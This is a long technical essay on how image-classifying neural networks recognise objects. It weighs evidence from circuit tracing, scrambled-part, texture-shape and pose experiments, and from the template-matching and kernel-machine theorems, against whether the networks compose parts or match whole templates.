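For a photograph of a freight car, the three strongest inputs to the freight-car feature were features for graffiti, containers and wheels. Graffiti is common on freight cars in ImageNet but doesn't make something a freight car. Kim and colleagues ablated misleading features like this one in seven classes, then tested whether the network still mistook images with only the misleading feature for members of the class. A randomly chosen image of the class outscored such an image 85.4% of the time before ablation and 90.4% afterwards. Overall ImageNet accuracy fell only from 84.9% to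 84.8%.

These ablations are good evidence that the network combines separate properties, including some it shouldn't rely on. They show less about how parts are arranged than InceptionV1's car detector does. Kim and colleagues averaged each feature over all the patches to keep the circuits small, so a circuit for a container above wheels looks the same as one for wheels above a container. The transformer has position features that could help it tell these apart, but the freight-car circuit doesn't show whether it does.

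The dictionaries are another source of uncertainty. Kim and colleagues cite a finding that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the method to an aircraft classifier and draws on earlier work that recommends testing each feature with controlled interventions as well as looking at the images that activate it most.

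### How selective the published circuits are

By 2020, Olah estimated that he and his colleagues understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's 10,000 units quite well. They understood about 80% of the units in the early layers, so the share must have been much lower in the later ones, where whole objects appear. The best evidence is for curve detectors, which are far from object recognition. Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the ten curve detectors but spent months.

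The researchers also chose their examples for clarity. In the article on equivariance, Olah and colleagues say they picked four curve detectors with clean weights and even spacing, and colour detectors with a simple circuit. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* partly makes up for this by letting readers browse each unit's connections to the 50 units it connects to most strongly in the layers before and after. But Voss and colleagues point out that a unit also has many small weights, and they don't know how much of the explanation depends on them.

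Automatic methods can cover more classes but give less detail about each. Andrade (2025), in *Isolating sparse category computing circuits*, removed connections from a classifier to leave a small circuit for each class. On new images, these circuits averaged 47.5% accuracy, compared with 52.3% for the full network. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* reports that a typical class needed only 5% of the connections to keep 85% of the original performance. In this network, the overlap between the circuits for different classes ranged from under 1% to over 99%, depending on the classes compared. Even a large overlap may consist mainly of edge detectors, which a network could also use to build templates.

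Some of these pruned circuits scored higher than the network they came from on the measure used in *Dissecting sparse circuits*. At its peak, the typical circuit reached 188% of the original's score with about 13% of the connections left. The suggested explanation is that the full network contains competing pathways that inhibit one another. A circuit that outperforms the original isn't an exact account of how the original works.

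Several circuits can also produce the same behaviour. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), which traces connections in large vision transformers, found partly overlapping sets of connections that produced similar behaviour, and proposes that researchers look for a range of plausible circuits instead of a single correct one. A network could therefore recognise a car from its windows and wheels in one circuit and match a more complete pattern in another, and a researcher who stopped at the first circuit would report only the recognition by parts.

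## Behavioural tests with scrambled parts, rearranged shapes and unusual poses

A behavioural test requires only an altered picture and the network's answer, whereas tracing a circuit requires the weights and can take months. Researchers can therefore run behavioural tests on dozens of networks, including commercial ones whose weights are secret. Some tests rearrange the parts of an object, and others show the whole object in an unfamiliar pose.

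### What each strategy predicts

Scrambling an object's parts should prevent recognition both by a template and by a network that combines features with their arrangement. A network that only checks which features are present, often called a bag-of-features model, should still recognise the object as long as the pieces stay intact.

A new pose should reduce accuracy most in a network that matches templates. A network that combines features with their arrangement should still recognise the object if the parts remain detectable and their relations stay the same, as they do in a shift. This network should fail when the object turns far enough to hide the parts, or when it has no detectors for the parts at the new angle.

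In the small grid, swapping the top and bottom rows of the three-by-three block that contains the T shows how well these predictions distinguish the strategies.

| Image | Template in one place | Template that slides | Largest horizontal and vertical bar responses | Unit that reads the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 5 | 5 | 3 and 3 | 6 |
| T with top and bottom rows swapped | 3 | 3 | 3 and 3 | 4 |
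| T, one column to the right | 2 | 5 | 3 and 3 | 6 |

The pooled bar responses, which also failed to separate the T from the L, are the same for all three images. The fixed template responds less to both the scrambled T and the moved T. The sliding template and the unit that reads the arrangement both respond less to the scrambled T and fully to the moved one, so we can't distinguish them using either change.

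### Classifying photographs from small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a network that can only use a bag of features. Their BagNet scores each small patch of the image for every class, independently of the other patches, and averages the scores. With patches 33 pixels wide, each covering about 2% of a standard 224-pixel image, BagNet had the correct class among its top five predictions for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. With 17-pixel patches, it did so for 80.5%, the same as AlexNet.

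Because each patch has its own score, Brendel and Bethge could see which patches mattered. The network often identified the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. Brendel and Bethge also point out that five loose wheels would give such a network more evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a bicycle would.

BagNet shows that a network can classify most ImageNet photographs without using the arrangement of their parts, but ordinary networks may work differently. Brendel and Bethge tested VGG-16 on images that an algorithm had scrambled into textures, which roughly preserve the local features but destroy the overall shape. Its accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the images very hard to recognise. The algorithm doesn't work for newer designs such as ResNet, so this result covers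 only one older network.

Another of their tests masks parts of an image one at a time and then together. In a bag with a linear classifier, the effect of masking several parts at once equals the sum of their separate effects. This isn't true of a unit that computes ReLU(a + b − 1), where a and b are 1 when a car's windows and wheels, respectively, are present. Masking either part lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the separate losses add up to 2, but masking both lowers it by only 1. VGG-16 showed few interactions of this kind between parts more than 30 pixels apart, while deeper and more accurate networks showed more. Additive effects don't prove that a network uses a bag, because a template's score is also a sum over pixels, so masking two parts of the T lowers it by the sum of the two losses.

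Scrambling an object's parts can rule out a whole-object template. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (Baker, Lu and colleagues, 2018) tested this with silhouettes. According to a later summary in *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, rearranging the parts of silhouettes that the networks had classified correctly reduced human accuracy to 28%, but the networks gave the same labels as before. When the researchers instead kept the overall shape and altered the fine detail of the outline, people had no difficulty, but the networks could no longer classify the objects. A bag-of-features account predicts both results, and they are strong evidence against whole-object templates in the networks tested, at least for silhouettes. Because the silhouettes had no surface texture, the features must have been short pieces of outline.

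### Texture against shape

The best-known test of this period uses images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used style transfer to make 1,280 of these images in 16 categories, then showed them to people and to four networks. When their answer matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

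GoogLeNet is another name for InceptionV1, the architecture in which Olah and colleagues found curve detectors and a car detector that responds to windows above wheels. A network can evidently contain units that detect composed shapes and still classify an image by its texture when shape and texture conflict. The test measures which cue determines the network's answer, so it can't establish that the network has no detectors for the other cue.

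The percentages also leave out answers that match neither identity, and such answers can be common. Baker and colleagues ran a similar test on VGG-19 with 40 silhouettes, each filled with another object's surface. The network's first choice matched the shape in five images, the texture in four and neither in the other 31. The network gave the texture's label a higher probability than the shape's in 23 images. *Configural relations* later described this result as networks classifying by texture, but a split of 23 to 17 doesn't support a claim that strong.

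Geirhos and colleagues also showed that the preference depends on the training images. They replaced the texture of every ImageNet photograph with the style of a randomly chosen painting and trained a new ResNet-50 on these images. Its share of shape answers was 81%, compared with 22% for a ResNet-50 trained on the original photographs. A BagNet with 9-pixel patches reached 70.0% top-five accuracy on ordinary ImageNet, but only 10.0% when trained and tested on the painted version. The painted styles therefore remove most of the local evidence that a network limited to very small features can use.

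### Removing one kind of evidence at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the conflict test was biased towards its conclusion. The "texture" in its images includes colour and pieces of outline. It also fills the background, so the texture class takes up far more of the image than the shape class. The human participants answered by clicking on small silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

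Burgert and colleagues weakened one kind of evidence at a time and measured the loss of accuracy, instead of setting two kinds against each other. They cut photographs into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt global shape, and used a six-by-six grid to disrupt local shape too. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to grey. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 photographs, 50 in each of 16 categories. The table gives the share of its original accuracy that each observer kept.

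| Observer | Shuffled, 3 × 3 | Shuffled, 6 × 6 | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| Vision transformer, trained on labels | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The first column is the most relevant to templates. A template of a whole object should stop matching when nine pieces of the object change places, but even the basic ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy. These networks can usually recognise an object from one or more large pieces, as people can.

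Burgert and colleagues conclude from the second column that the basic network relies on local shape. But cutting an image into small pieces also hurts a bag-of-features network. When a 33-pixel window slides over a 224-pixel image one pixel at a time, about 44% of its positions lie inside a single piece of the three-by-three grid. On the six-by-six grid only 2% do, so most of the patches that a 33-pixel BagNet uses would contain a cut. The fall to 28% fits a network that collects medium-sized local features and ignores their arrangement, so it doesn't contradict Brendel and Bethge.

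The comparison with texture is also uneven. In Burgert and colleagues' own check on 800 images, a nearly identical smoothing filter left about 52% of the measured texture, whereas the six-by-six shuffle left about 18% of the measured shape. A gentler treatment will usually reduce accuracy less, whatever the network relies on. The researchers acknowledge that their treatments reduce each kind of evidence without eliminating it, and that shuffling adds block-shaped artefacts. Some modern training methods also blank out parts of the training images, which may prepare a network for shuffled ones.

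Their results from other fields again suggest that the training data influence what a network relies on. A ResNet-50 trained on satellite and aerial images depended much more on texture, and one trained on medical images depended more on colour.

### The same pieces in two arrangements

Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, tested whether networks can use the arrangement of a picture's pieces when the pieces alone are ambiguous. They used pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces, which form a wolf in one arrangement, for example, and an elephant in the other. Shuffling a photograph doesn't test this ability, because it only shows whether a network needs the arrangement.

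An image generator made both pictures at once, starting from random noise and removing a little at a time. At each step, Doshi and colleagues had it compute one correction that would make the current image more like a wolf and another that would make the rearranged image more like an elephant. They moved the second correction back into the first arrangement and added the two together. The finished set had 72 pairs, drawn from nine kinds of animal.

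A network's configural shape score is the percentage of pairs in which it labels both pictures correctly. Random guessing among nine animals would succeed on 1 pair in 81, or 1.2%. A pure bag-of-features network would score 0, because it would give both pictures the same label. The test is stricter than ordinary accuracy, on which such a network could still get half the pictures right.

BagNets scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, or one to four pairs. Although they classify ImageNet photographs fairly well, features at the joins between pieces, which differ between the two pictures, are evidently not enough for this test. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 16.7%. The best of the 86 networks were vision transformers trained without labels or on captioned pictures. Some versions of DINOv2 were near the top, including a medium-sized one that scored 61.1%, and EVA-CLIP scored 77.8%. Doshi and colleagues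 say that the best scores approach those of people.

Accuracy on photographs was a poor predictor of the configural score. A transformer trained on ImageNet labels had an ImageNet accuracy of 76.4% and a configural score of 23.6%, while SigLIP, a transformer trained on captions, had scores of 75.0% and 77.8%. Other differences between the two could explain part of the gap. The anagrams look like paintings in black on a grey background, and networks trained on pictures from the web may have seen more paintings. SigLIP was also tested by comparing the picture with the animals' names, while the other transformer had a trained classifier.

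Doshi and colleagues then restricted attention, the mechanism that passes information between patches, in one layer of the vision transformers at a time. In DINOv2, the score dropped sharply when each patch in a middle layer could exchange information only with patches up to two steps away. It hardly changed when the exchange was limited to patches farther away. The two-step neighbourhood is up to five patches, or 70 pixels, across, and an uncropped puzzle piece is 64 pixels wide, so the middle layers rely on exchanges over distances longer than a piece. The transformer with the low score depended less on these long-range exchanges.

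They also measured how similar a network's responses to two images were at each layer. In EVA-CLIP's early layers, responses to two pictures made of the same pieces were similar even when one showed a wolf and the other an elephant. Just past the middle of the network, responses to pictures of the same animal began to grow similar, and by the last layers shared pieces made no difference. In ResNet-50's final layer, shared pieces still affected the similarity more than the animal did.

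### Where the anagram and suppression results meet

Both studies find that the basic ResNet-50 depends little on global arrangement. It kept most of its accuracy on photographs cut into nine shuffled pieces and failed most of the anagrams. Both also find fault with the texture-shape conflict test. When Doshi and colleagues removed the conflicting texture from the background, the networks' shape scores rose substantially, which supports Burgert's complaint about the background. Training on painted images raised the shape score in the conflict test but had little or no effect on the anagram score, so weakening a network's use of texture evidently doesn't make it use arrangement.

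Doshi and colleagues describe current networks as relying mainly on local texture, while Burgert and colleagues describe the local evidence as shape. Neither study settles the disagreement, because a short piece of outline can count as either texture or shape, and smoothing left half the measured texture in place.

CLIP, which is trained on captions, was the most tolerant of shuffling among the networks that Burgert and colleagues compared. Its relatives SigLIP and EVA-CLIP, also trained on captions, did best on anagrams, which require sensitivity to arrangement. These results are compatible because the tests put different demands on a network. An intact trunk is enough to identify an elephant in a shuffled photograph, but no single piece of an anagram is enough, so the network has to use the arrangement. People can also recognise objects in shuffled photographs and use arrangement to solve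 anagrams.

This weakens the prediction that a network that composes features should fail on scrambled images. It should fail only when no single part is enough to identify the object. A network that still recognises scrambled objects may compose parts when it has to, but it can't depend solely on whole-object templates.

### Familiar objects in strange poses

When a solid object changes pose, its image changes but its parts stay in the same physical arrangement. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested the classifier Inception-v3 on images of computer models of 30 objects found around traffic, including a school bus and a fire truck. The classifier named the objects correctly 83% of the time in views typical of ImageNet, but its median accuracy across the objects was 3.09% when they were in random positions and orientations.

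Random poses also varied the distance from the camera, making some objects very small in the image, so the low figure can't be attributed to rotation alone. Alcorn and colleagues also started from poses that the network had classified correctly and changed one aspect of the pose at a time. The smallest rotation that caused an error was typically 8 to 10 degrees, depending on the axis, and a sideways shift of two pixels could also cause one. The network did much better on ball-like objects, which look similar from every side.

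Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, tested rotation separately from other changes. They showed 51 computer-generated objects without backgrounds, each upright and in up to two unusual orientations, and asked people and networks to choose between two names, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Observer | Upright | Unusual orientation |
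|---|---|---|
| Humans, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| Humans, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| Humans, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

The image classifiers scored between 91% and 100% when the objects were turned only 10 degrees from upright, so the artificial look of the pictures wasn't the problem. This also suggests that the tiny rotations in Alcorn's experiment don't set a limit for classifiers in general. Alcorn and colleagues used an older network that had to choose among 1,000 classes, and many of their starting poses were already unusual.

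Ollikka and colleagues chose almost half of the unusual orientations because another network, EfficientNet, had misclassified them. The five classifiers averaged 80% accuracy on the orientations that EfficientNet had classified correctly and 54% on the others. Selecting orientations this way exaggerates the networks' weakness, but people were almost perfect on both sets.

When people saw each picture for only 40 milliseconds, their accuracy fell close to the classifiers', but they made different mistakes. For example, the classifiers mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, probably because of its thin legs, and people mostly didn't. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that networks rely on details and people on overall structure. That would fit the results on scrambled silhouettes, but the evidence for it here is only a handful of examples.

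The vision-language models in the table date from 2024. In two tests from 2026, newer models had to judge the rotation itself instead of naming the object. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026), they had to say whether one picture was a rotated version of another. GPT-5.2 recognised 53% of the rotated pairs of printed letters and 70% of those from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 79% of the printed pairs and 55% of the Omniglot pairs. Models rarely mistook different characters for rotated versions of each other, and they did much better with photographs than with sketches, which suggests that they first identify the object in each picture and then compare the identities.

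*Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) reports that nine open models could detect 84.2% of the time that an object had rotated. They estimated a coarse angle correctly only 39.2% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing and 88.9% for people. Commercial models scored higher but showed the same pattern. A network can name an object without estimating how far it has turned, so these failures are compatible with Gemini's success on Ollikka's test. But they make it less likely that the models name a rotated object by estimating its rotation and internally turning it upright.

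Tolerance to viewpoint also varies by object. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) compared networks on objects seen from increasingly unfamiliar angles. DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, was generally the best, but at the most extreme angles it was among the worst for coat racks and guitar stands. SigLIP2 had one of the highest configural scores but got much worse at extreme viewpoints. Those two results come from different tasks, but they suggest that a network can use the arrangement of parts in familiar views without tolerating large changes of view.

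### Why failures of pose are ambiguous

We would expect SigLIP2's combination of strengths from a store of familiar views, but also from part detectors trained on only a few angles of each part. Networks trained on restricted poses show the same kind of failure, which missing data can cause under either strategy.

More training data helps. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) found that very large networks trained on hundreds of millions or billions of images were quite robust. Ollikka and colleagues report that EfficientNet, one of these networks, failed on only 14.5% of random orientations. Gemini's near-human score could likewise reflect an unusual training set, or an ability to process the picture again using the two names offered as answers, as Ollikka and colleagues suggest people do.

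Alcorn and colleagues added strange poses to AlexNet's training data. Its median error on random poses of the 30 training objects fell from 99.7% to 6.7%, but on seven new objects from the same classes it fell only from 99.8% to 89.2%. This poor transfer between objects is evidence for template matching, because a detector for wheels seen from below should help with any vehicle. But the network might have learned parts specific to the 30 training objects, including their surface patterns.

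A network can change which of the available features it uses without any change in its detectors. In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2021) trained convolutional networks on new objects with several features that predicted the correct category to different degrees. The networks always learned to use the most predictive feature, even when they had earlier been trained to prefer shape and their convolutional layers were kept fixed. People often ignored highly predictive features and relied on overall shape or colour. A network's behaviour in a test can therefore reflect its most recent training as much as the features it contains.

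### Ablations that would separate the explanations

The anagram results leave two explanations for a high score. DINOv2 might detect trunks, ears and legs and then check their arrangement, or it might combine edges from all over the image directly into a pattern of the whole elephant. Both require information to pass between distant parts of the image, so restricting attention can't distinguish them. Doshi and colleagues say they didn't test how networks compose parts.

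Moving a part inside the network would be more informative than moving it in the picture. A researcher could use a sparse autoencoder to find a feature for trunks in a layer before distant patches exchange information, then remove that feature from the patches where the trunk is and add it at the same strength to patches elsewhere, leaving the edge and curve features unchanged. If the network composes parts, its response to the elephant should fall, much as it would if the trunk had moved in the picture. If it matches a template made directly of edges, the change should have little effect, because the trunk feature isn't an input to the template.

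A null result would need a control, since the network could have a second circuit for trunks. Moving the edge features in the same region should reduce a template's response, which would confirm that the method can detect templates. Ablating an ear feature would show whether the network uses it to recognise rabbits, cats and elephants alike.

The retrained AlexNet would be a good subject for testing pose because 20 of its 30 objects were vehicles, many of which share parts such as wheels and windows. The researcher would find the units that respond to the new poses, ablate them one at a time, and check whether each ablation impairs recognition of one object over a narrow range of angles or of several vehicles at once. Tracing those units' weights back through the earlier layers would show whether they take input from the whole outline or from one part.

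## The argument that every deep network is a template matcher

Ablating a network's features for trunks or wheels is only worthwhile if matching templates and combining parts are different ways of recognizing objects. Two mathematical results appear to remove this difference. According to one, every ReLU network compares each image with a template, and according to the other, every network trained by gradient descent compares each image with the training examples. Both hold under fairly broad conditions, so we need to ask how much of the distinction remains.

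### A template for every input

For any one image, each ReLU in a network outputs either its weighted sum unchanged or zero. Once we know which units do which, the whole network reduces to weighted sums of weighted sums, and these multiply out to a single weighted sum of the pixels:

f(x) = A(x)·x + b(x)

A(x) has one weight for each pixel, b(x) is a single number, and both stay the same until a unit switches on or off. In *Mad Max*, Randall Balestriero and Richard Baraniuk prove this for a large class of networks, including convolutional ones with max pooling. They call A(x) a template that depends on the input and conclude that deep networks are template matchers.

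A network with two inputs and two units is enough to see how the template changes:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

At (2, 1), both units are on. Their weights, (1, 1) and (1, −1), add up to the template (2, 0), which scores 4 on this input. At (1, 2), the second unit is off, so the template is (1, 1) and the score is 3.

A(x) is also the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels. Researchers were already drawing this gradient as a heatmap called a saliency map. Balestriero and Baraniuk drew it for a photograph of an aeroplane and a handwritten 8. They saw some resemblance to the objects or their negatives, but conceded that the templates can look incoherent. They noted that the template of the correct class matched the image well. In a network without biases, this must happen whenever the network classifies the image correctly, because b(x) is zero and the match with a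 class's template is that class's score.

In a network with biases, b(x) can matter more than the match. Balestriero and Baraniuk trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and classified the test images with and without b(x). A network trained without biases or batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's responses, reached 76.0% accuracy from the templates alone. A network trained with both reached 80.6% with b(x) but only 34.6% without it. For that network, it would be misleading to say that the best-matching template determines the answer.

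*Mad Max* also contains a result that looks much more like memorisation. Suppose a network can use any templates for each training image, with a limit on their total size. Training error is then lowest when the template for the correct class is a positive multiple of the image and those for all the other classes are negative multiples of it. With ten classes, the correct template is nine times as strong as each of the others. In experiments, a larger network came closer to this pattern than a smaller one. But real networks can't set each template independently, because the same units help build the templates for many images.

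### Two units and four templates

The two-unit network has four templates, one for each combination of units that are on: (2, 0), (1, 1), (1, −1) and (0, 0). Each additional unit can double the number, so 20 units with independent weights can produce over a million templates. The network stores only 20 patterns and makes each template by adding up the patterns whose units are on. So the important questions are how many templates a network can produce and whether it builds them from the same pieces.

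One could also build a template matcher that stores all four patterns separately and keeps the highest score:

f(x₁, x₂) = max(2x₁, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂, 0)

This template matcher gives the same output as the two-unit network for every input, so no behavioural test could tell them apart, but removing a piece from each can. The table compares the network after ablating its second unit with the template matcher after deleting the template (2, 0).

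| Input | Template in use | Output of either system | Network without its second unit | Template matcher without (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (2, 0) | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 2) | (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| (1, −2) | (1, −1) | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Deleting a stored template affects only the inputs that used it, but ablating the shared unit also damages the response to (1, −2), which uses a different template.

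Most trained networks aren't equivalent to a template matcher even in this limited sense. The network's output equals the maximum in the example above, but this depends on both units' outputs having positive weights. If the network subtracts the second unit instead, its template at (2, 1) is (0, 2), which scores 2, although its template (1, 1) would score 3. The network uses the template that its active units produce, even if another would score higher. Balestriero and Baraniuk prove that a ReLU network always picks the best-scoring template if all weights after the first layer are zero or positive. They describe the general case as greedy matching, in which each layer makes its choice before the next. Negative weights are common in later layers, as in the inhibition in InceptionV1's car detector.

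The template alone doesn't show how the network built it. On the small grid, the sliding T template and the unit that detects the arrangement of bars both have a T-shaped A(x) that moves with the letter, so their saliency maps would look nearly the same.

### Comparing an image with the training set

The other result concerns kernel machines, which classify an input by comparing it with stored examples:

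f(x) = b + a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + …

A kernel machine uses a kernel K to measure how similar two inputs are, and has a learned coefficient a for each training example. Pedro Domingos argued in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020) that deep networks are approximately kernel machines. On this view, they memorise the training data and use it directly for prediction, and deep learning does not deserve its reputation for discovering new representations.

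The argument starts from a single training step. Let g(x) be the gradient of the output for image x with respect to the weights, which lists how much the output would change if each weight increased slightly. A step that raises the output for a training image x₁ moves the weights in the direction g(x₁). It therefore changes the output for any other image x in proportion to g(x)·g(x₁). Adding up these changes over all N training examples and the whole of training gives

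f_T(x) = f₀(x) − (1/N) Σₙ ∫ L′ₙ(t) g_t(x)·g_t(xₙ) dt

Here f₀ is the untrained network, f_T is the network at the end of training, and L′ₙ is the slope of the error for example n. Domingos's kernel, called the path kernel, is the similarity accumulated along the way:

K(x, xₙ) = ∫ g_t(x)·g_t(xₙ) dt

For a single linear unit, g(x) is the image itself, so the kernel measures pixel overlap and the theorem describes a comparison of whole images. Hidden layers can change this. Suppose training changes only one weight, which multiplies the response of a unit on the small grid. The similarity of two images is then the product of the unit's responses to them. If the unit is the fixed T template, a T is more similar to a plus (5 × 3 = 15) than to a moved T (5 × 2 = 10). If the unit reads the arrangement of bars, the T is more similar to the moved T (6 × 6 = 36) than to the plus (6 × 5 = 30).

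Both networks are kernel machines, but only the one with bar detectors treats the moved T as more similar to the original T than the plus is. Guo, He and Morel (2026) point out more generally, in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, that images far apart in pixel space can be close in gradient space. A network can therefore compare images with training examples and still extract features, since its features can determine which images count as similar.

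### Coefficients that depend on the input

Turning the sum over training into the formula for a kernel machine requires moving L′ₙ out of the integral. The resulting coefficient is an average of L′ₙ over training, with each moment weighted by the similarity between x and xₙ at that moment. The coefficient therefore depends on x, whereas a true kernel machine uses the same coefficients for every input.

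The path kernel, which is the total similarity between two images over training, isn't enough to predict the output. Suppose there is one training image, and training has two equal periods. The training image pulls the output up with strength 1 in the first period and 0.1 in the second, when its error is nearly gone. A new image p has a similarity of 1 to the training image in the first period and 3 in the second, while another, q, has 3 and then 1. Both have a path kernel of 4, but the training image adds 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 to the output for p and 3 + 0.1 = 3.1 to the output for q.

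Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, call the dependence on x difficult to interpret. They point out that the output's rate of change is exactly a kernel machine at each moment, with a kernel that changes over time. In their tests, the kernel helped to explain predictions on simple, low-dimensional tasks, but its usefulness was limited for a network trained on the connectivity of shapes, a problem related to the one the perceptron could not solve.

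Later work removed some of the approximations. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2023) derives an exact formula for networks of ordinary size trained in steps of ordinary size. For each step, the formula uses the training images' gradients at the old weights and averages the new image's gradient along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones. The result is a sum of kernel machines, one for each step, which becomes a single kernel machine if L′ₙ never changes. Bell and colleagues keep L′ₙ constant by counting the final conversion to log-probabilities as part of the network. The error is then minus the log-probability of the correct class, so its slope is always −1. They also need the untrained network to give the same output for every image, so they start with the last layer's weights at zero.

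Guo and colleagues extended the theorem to training on random batches and to common optimisers such as Adam. Their formula describes the expected output, with an error that shrinks in proportion to the learning rate. The formula assumes smooth activation functions, so it doesn't cover ReLU networks, for which A(x) is exact.

Even in an exact formula, the kernel depends on gradients from every stage of training, so the final weights aren't enough to calculate it. The term for one training image also doesn't give the effect of leaving that image out, because training without it would follow a different path and change the kernel for all the other images.

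### Training that leaves the features unchanged

The coefficients don't depend on x if the kernel stays constant throughout training, because every moment then has the same weight in the average. This happens in lazy training, where the weights barely move and the hidden units keep nearly the same features they had at random initialization. In rich training, also called feature learning, the hidden units change, and the kernel changes with them.

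*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) showed that whether training is lazy depends on scale. If a network's output is multiplied by 100, a weight change one hundredth the size has the same effect on the output, so training can fit the labels before the hidden units have changed noticeably. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) explains that infinitely wide networks with the standard scaling are lazy too. Perin and Deny's theory of rotation is about these infinitely wide networks, which come closest to Domingos's description.

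Successful vision networks don't seem to work this way. Chizat and colleagues found that common convolutional networks performed worse when training was lazy. According to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, during rich training the kernel moves towards the function being learned, which can greatly reduce the number of examples the network needs. *Lazy vs hasty* (2022) concludes that the kernel approximation alone can't explain deep networks.

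*Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019) measures the difference by the relative change in the kernel at the end of training:

‖K_end − K_start‖ / ‖K_start‖

K is now a table of g(x)·g(x′) for every pair of test images, and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The ratio is near zero in lazy training and reaches about 1 at the border between the two regimes. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) describes other measures, including how far the weights have moved from their starting values and how well the kernel lines up with another kernel, such as one built from the labels. Most of these require the starting weights, which people who download a trained network seldom have.

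A large change shows that the network has learned new features, but these can be templates. Take a network with one hidden unit and no activation function, f(x) = v(w·x). Its kernel is

K(x, x′) = v²(x·x′) + (w·x)(w·x′)

With v = 1 and w = 0, the kernel gives the T a similarity of 5 to itself and 2 to an L in the same block. With v = 1 and w equal to the T minus the L, these similarities become 14 and −7. The relative change in the kernel for these two letters is about 2.4, which is well into the rich regime. The similarity between the letters is now negative, matching their opposite labels, but the hidden unit compares the input with two whole letters. In dense associative memories with a high power, the memories also started out random and became recognisable digits.

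Fixed features can also be shared parts. Someone could take the curve detectors that Olah's program set by hand and train only an output layer on top of them. The features would never change, yet every class could use them. The lazy–rich distinction describes where a network's features come from, so we still have to look at the features to find out what they detect.

Rich training can find patterns that lazy training can't. In *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025), networks had to judge whether two symbols were the same. Rich networks learned units whose weights for the two symbols were either parallel or opposite, like (1, 1) and (1, −1) in the two-unit example. A unit with opposite weights gives zero for any two identical symbols, including symbols that weren't in the training data. Lazy networks couldn't form such units, and the lazier the training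 was, the more data the networks needed.

### Tables that explain as much as features

Networks may not compute with features either. A team at Google DeepMind raised a version of this doubt after trying to explain how a language model recalls which sport each of 1,500 athletes plays. They isolated the layers responsible, about 50,000 units, but couldn't work out how those units produce the answers.

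They observed that, over any finite set of inputs, a unit is exactly equivalent to a lookup table. A unit that outputs 3 for one athlete and 1 for another can be described as three times "is the first athlete" plus one times "is the second", and so on for the other athletes. Likewise, a unit in a digit classifier has a table with 70,000 entries, one for each image in MNIST, and the network's score for a digit is a sum of such tables.

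Google DeepMind notes that for a unit that detects a vertical edge, the table is correct but the edge is a more useful explanation. The edge explanation is much shorter and also predicts the unit's response to images outside the table. The team argues that for pure memorisation, the table is the only explanation available, because the inputs share no property that helps to predict the answer. Pellegrini and Biroli's arbitrary groups of ImageNet classes came close to this case, and their network developed no local detectors.

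Between these extremes, a table of whole objects can explain a network as well as features do. For example, the T, the upside-down T, the L and the upside-down L each combine a horizontal bar at the top or bottom with a vertical bar in the centre or on the left. Suppose a layer represents these four letters as the corners of a square. Its responses to them can be reproduced perfectly with two features, one for each bar's position, or with four features, one for each letter.

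The descriptions predict different results from interventions. If the network uses the bars' positions, the change in the layer's response that turns a T into an upside-down L should also turn an upside-down T into an L, because the shapes in each pair differ only in where the vertical bar is.

If the network instead stores each letter separately, in four perpendicular directions, the same change would add the upside-down L's response without removing the upside-down T's. A description by features also becomes much shorter than a list of objects as the number of properties grows, since ten independent properties with two possible values each define 1,024 objects.

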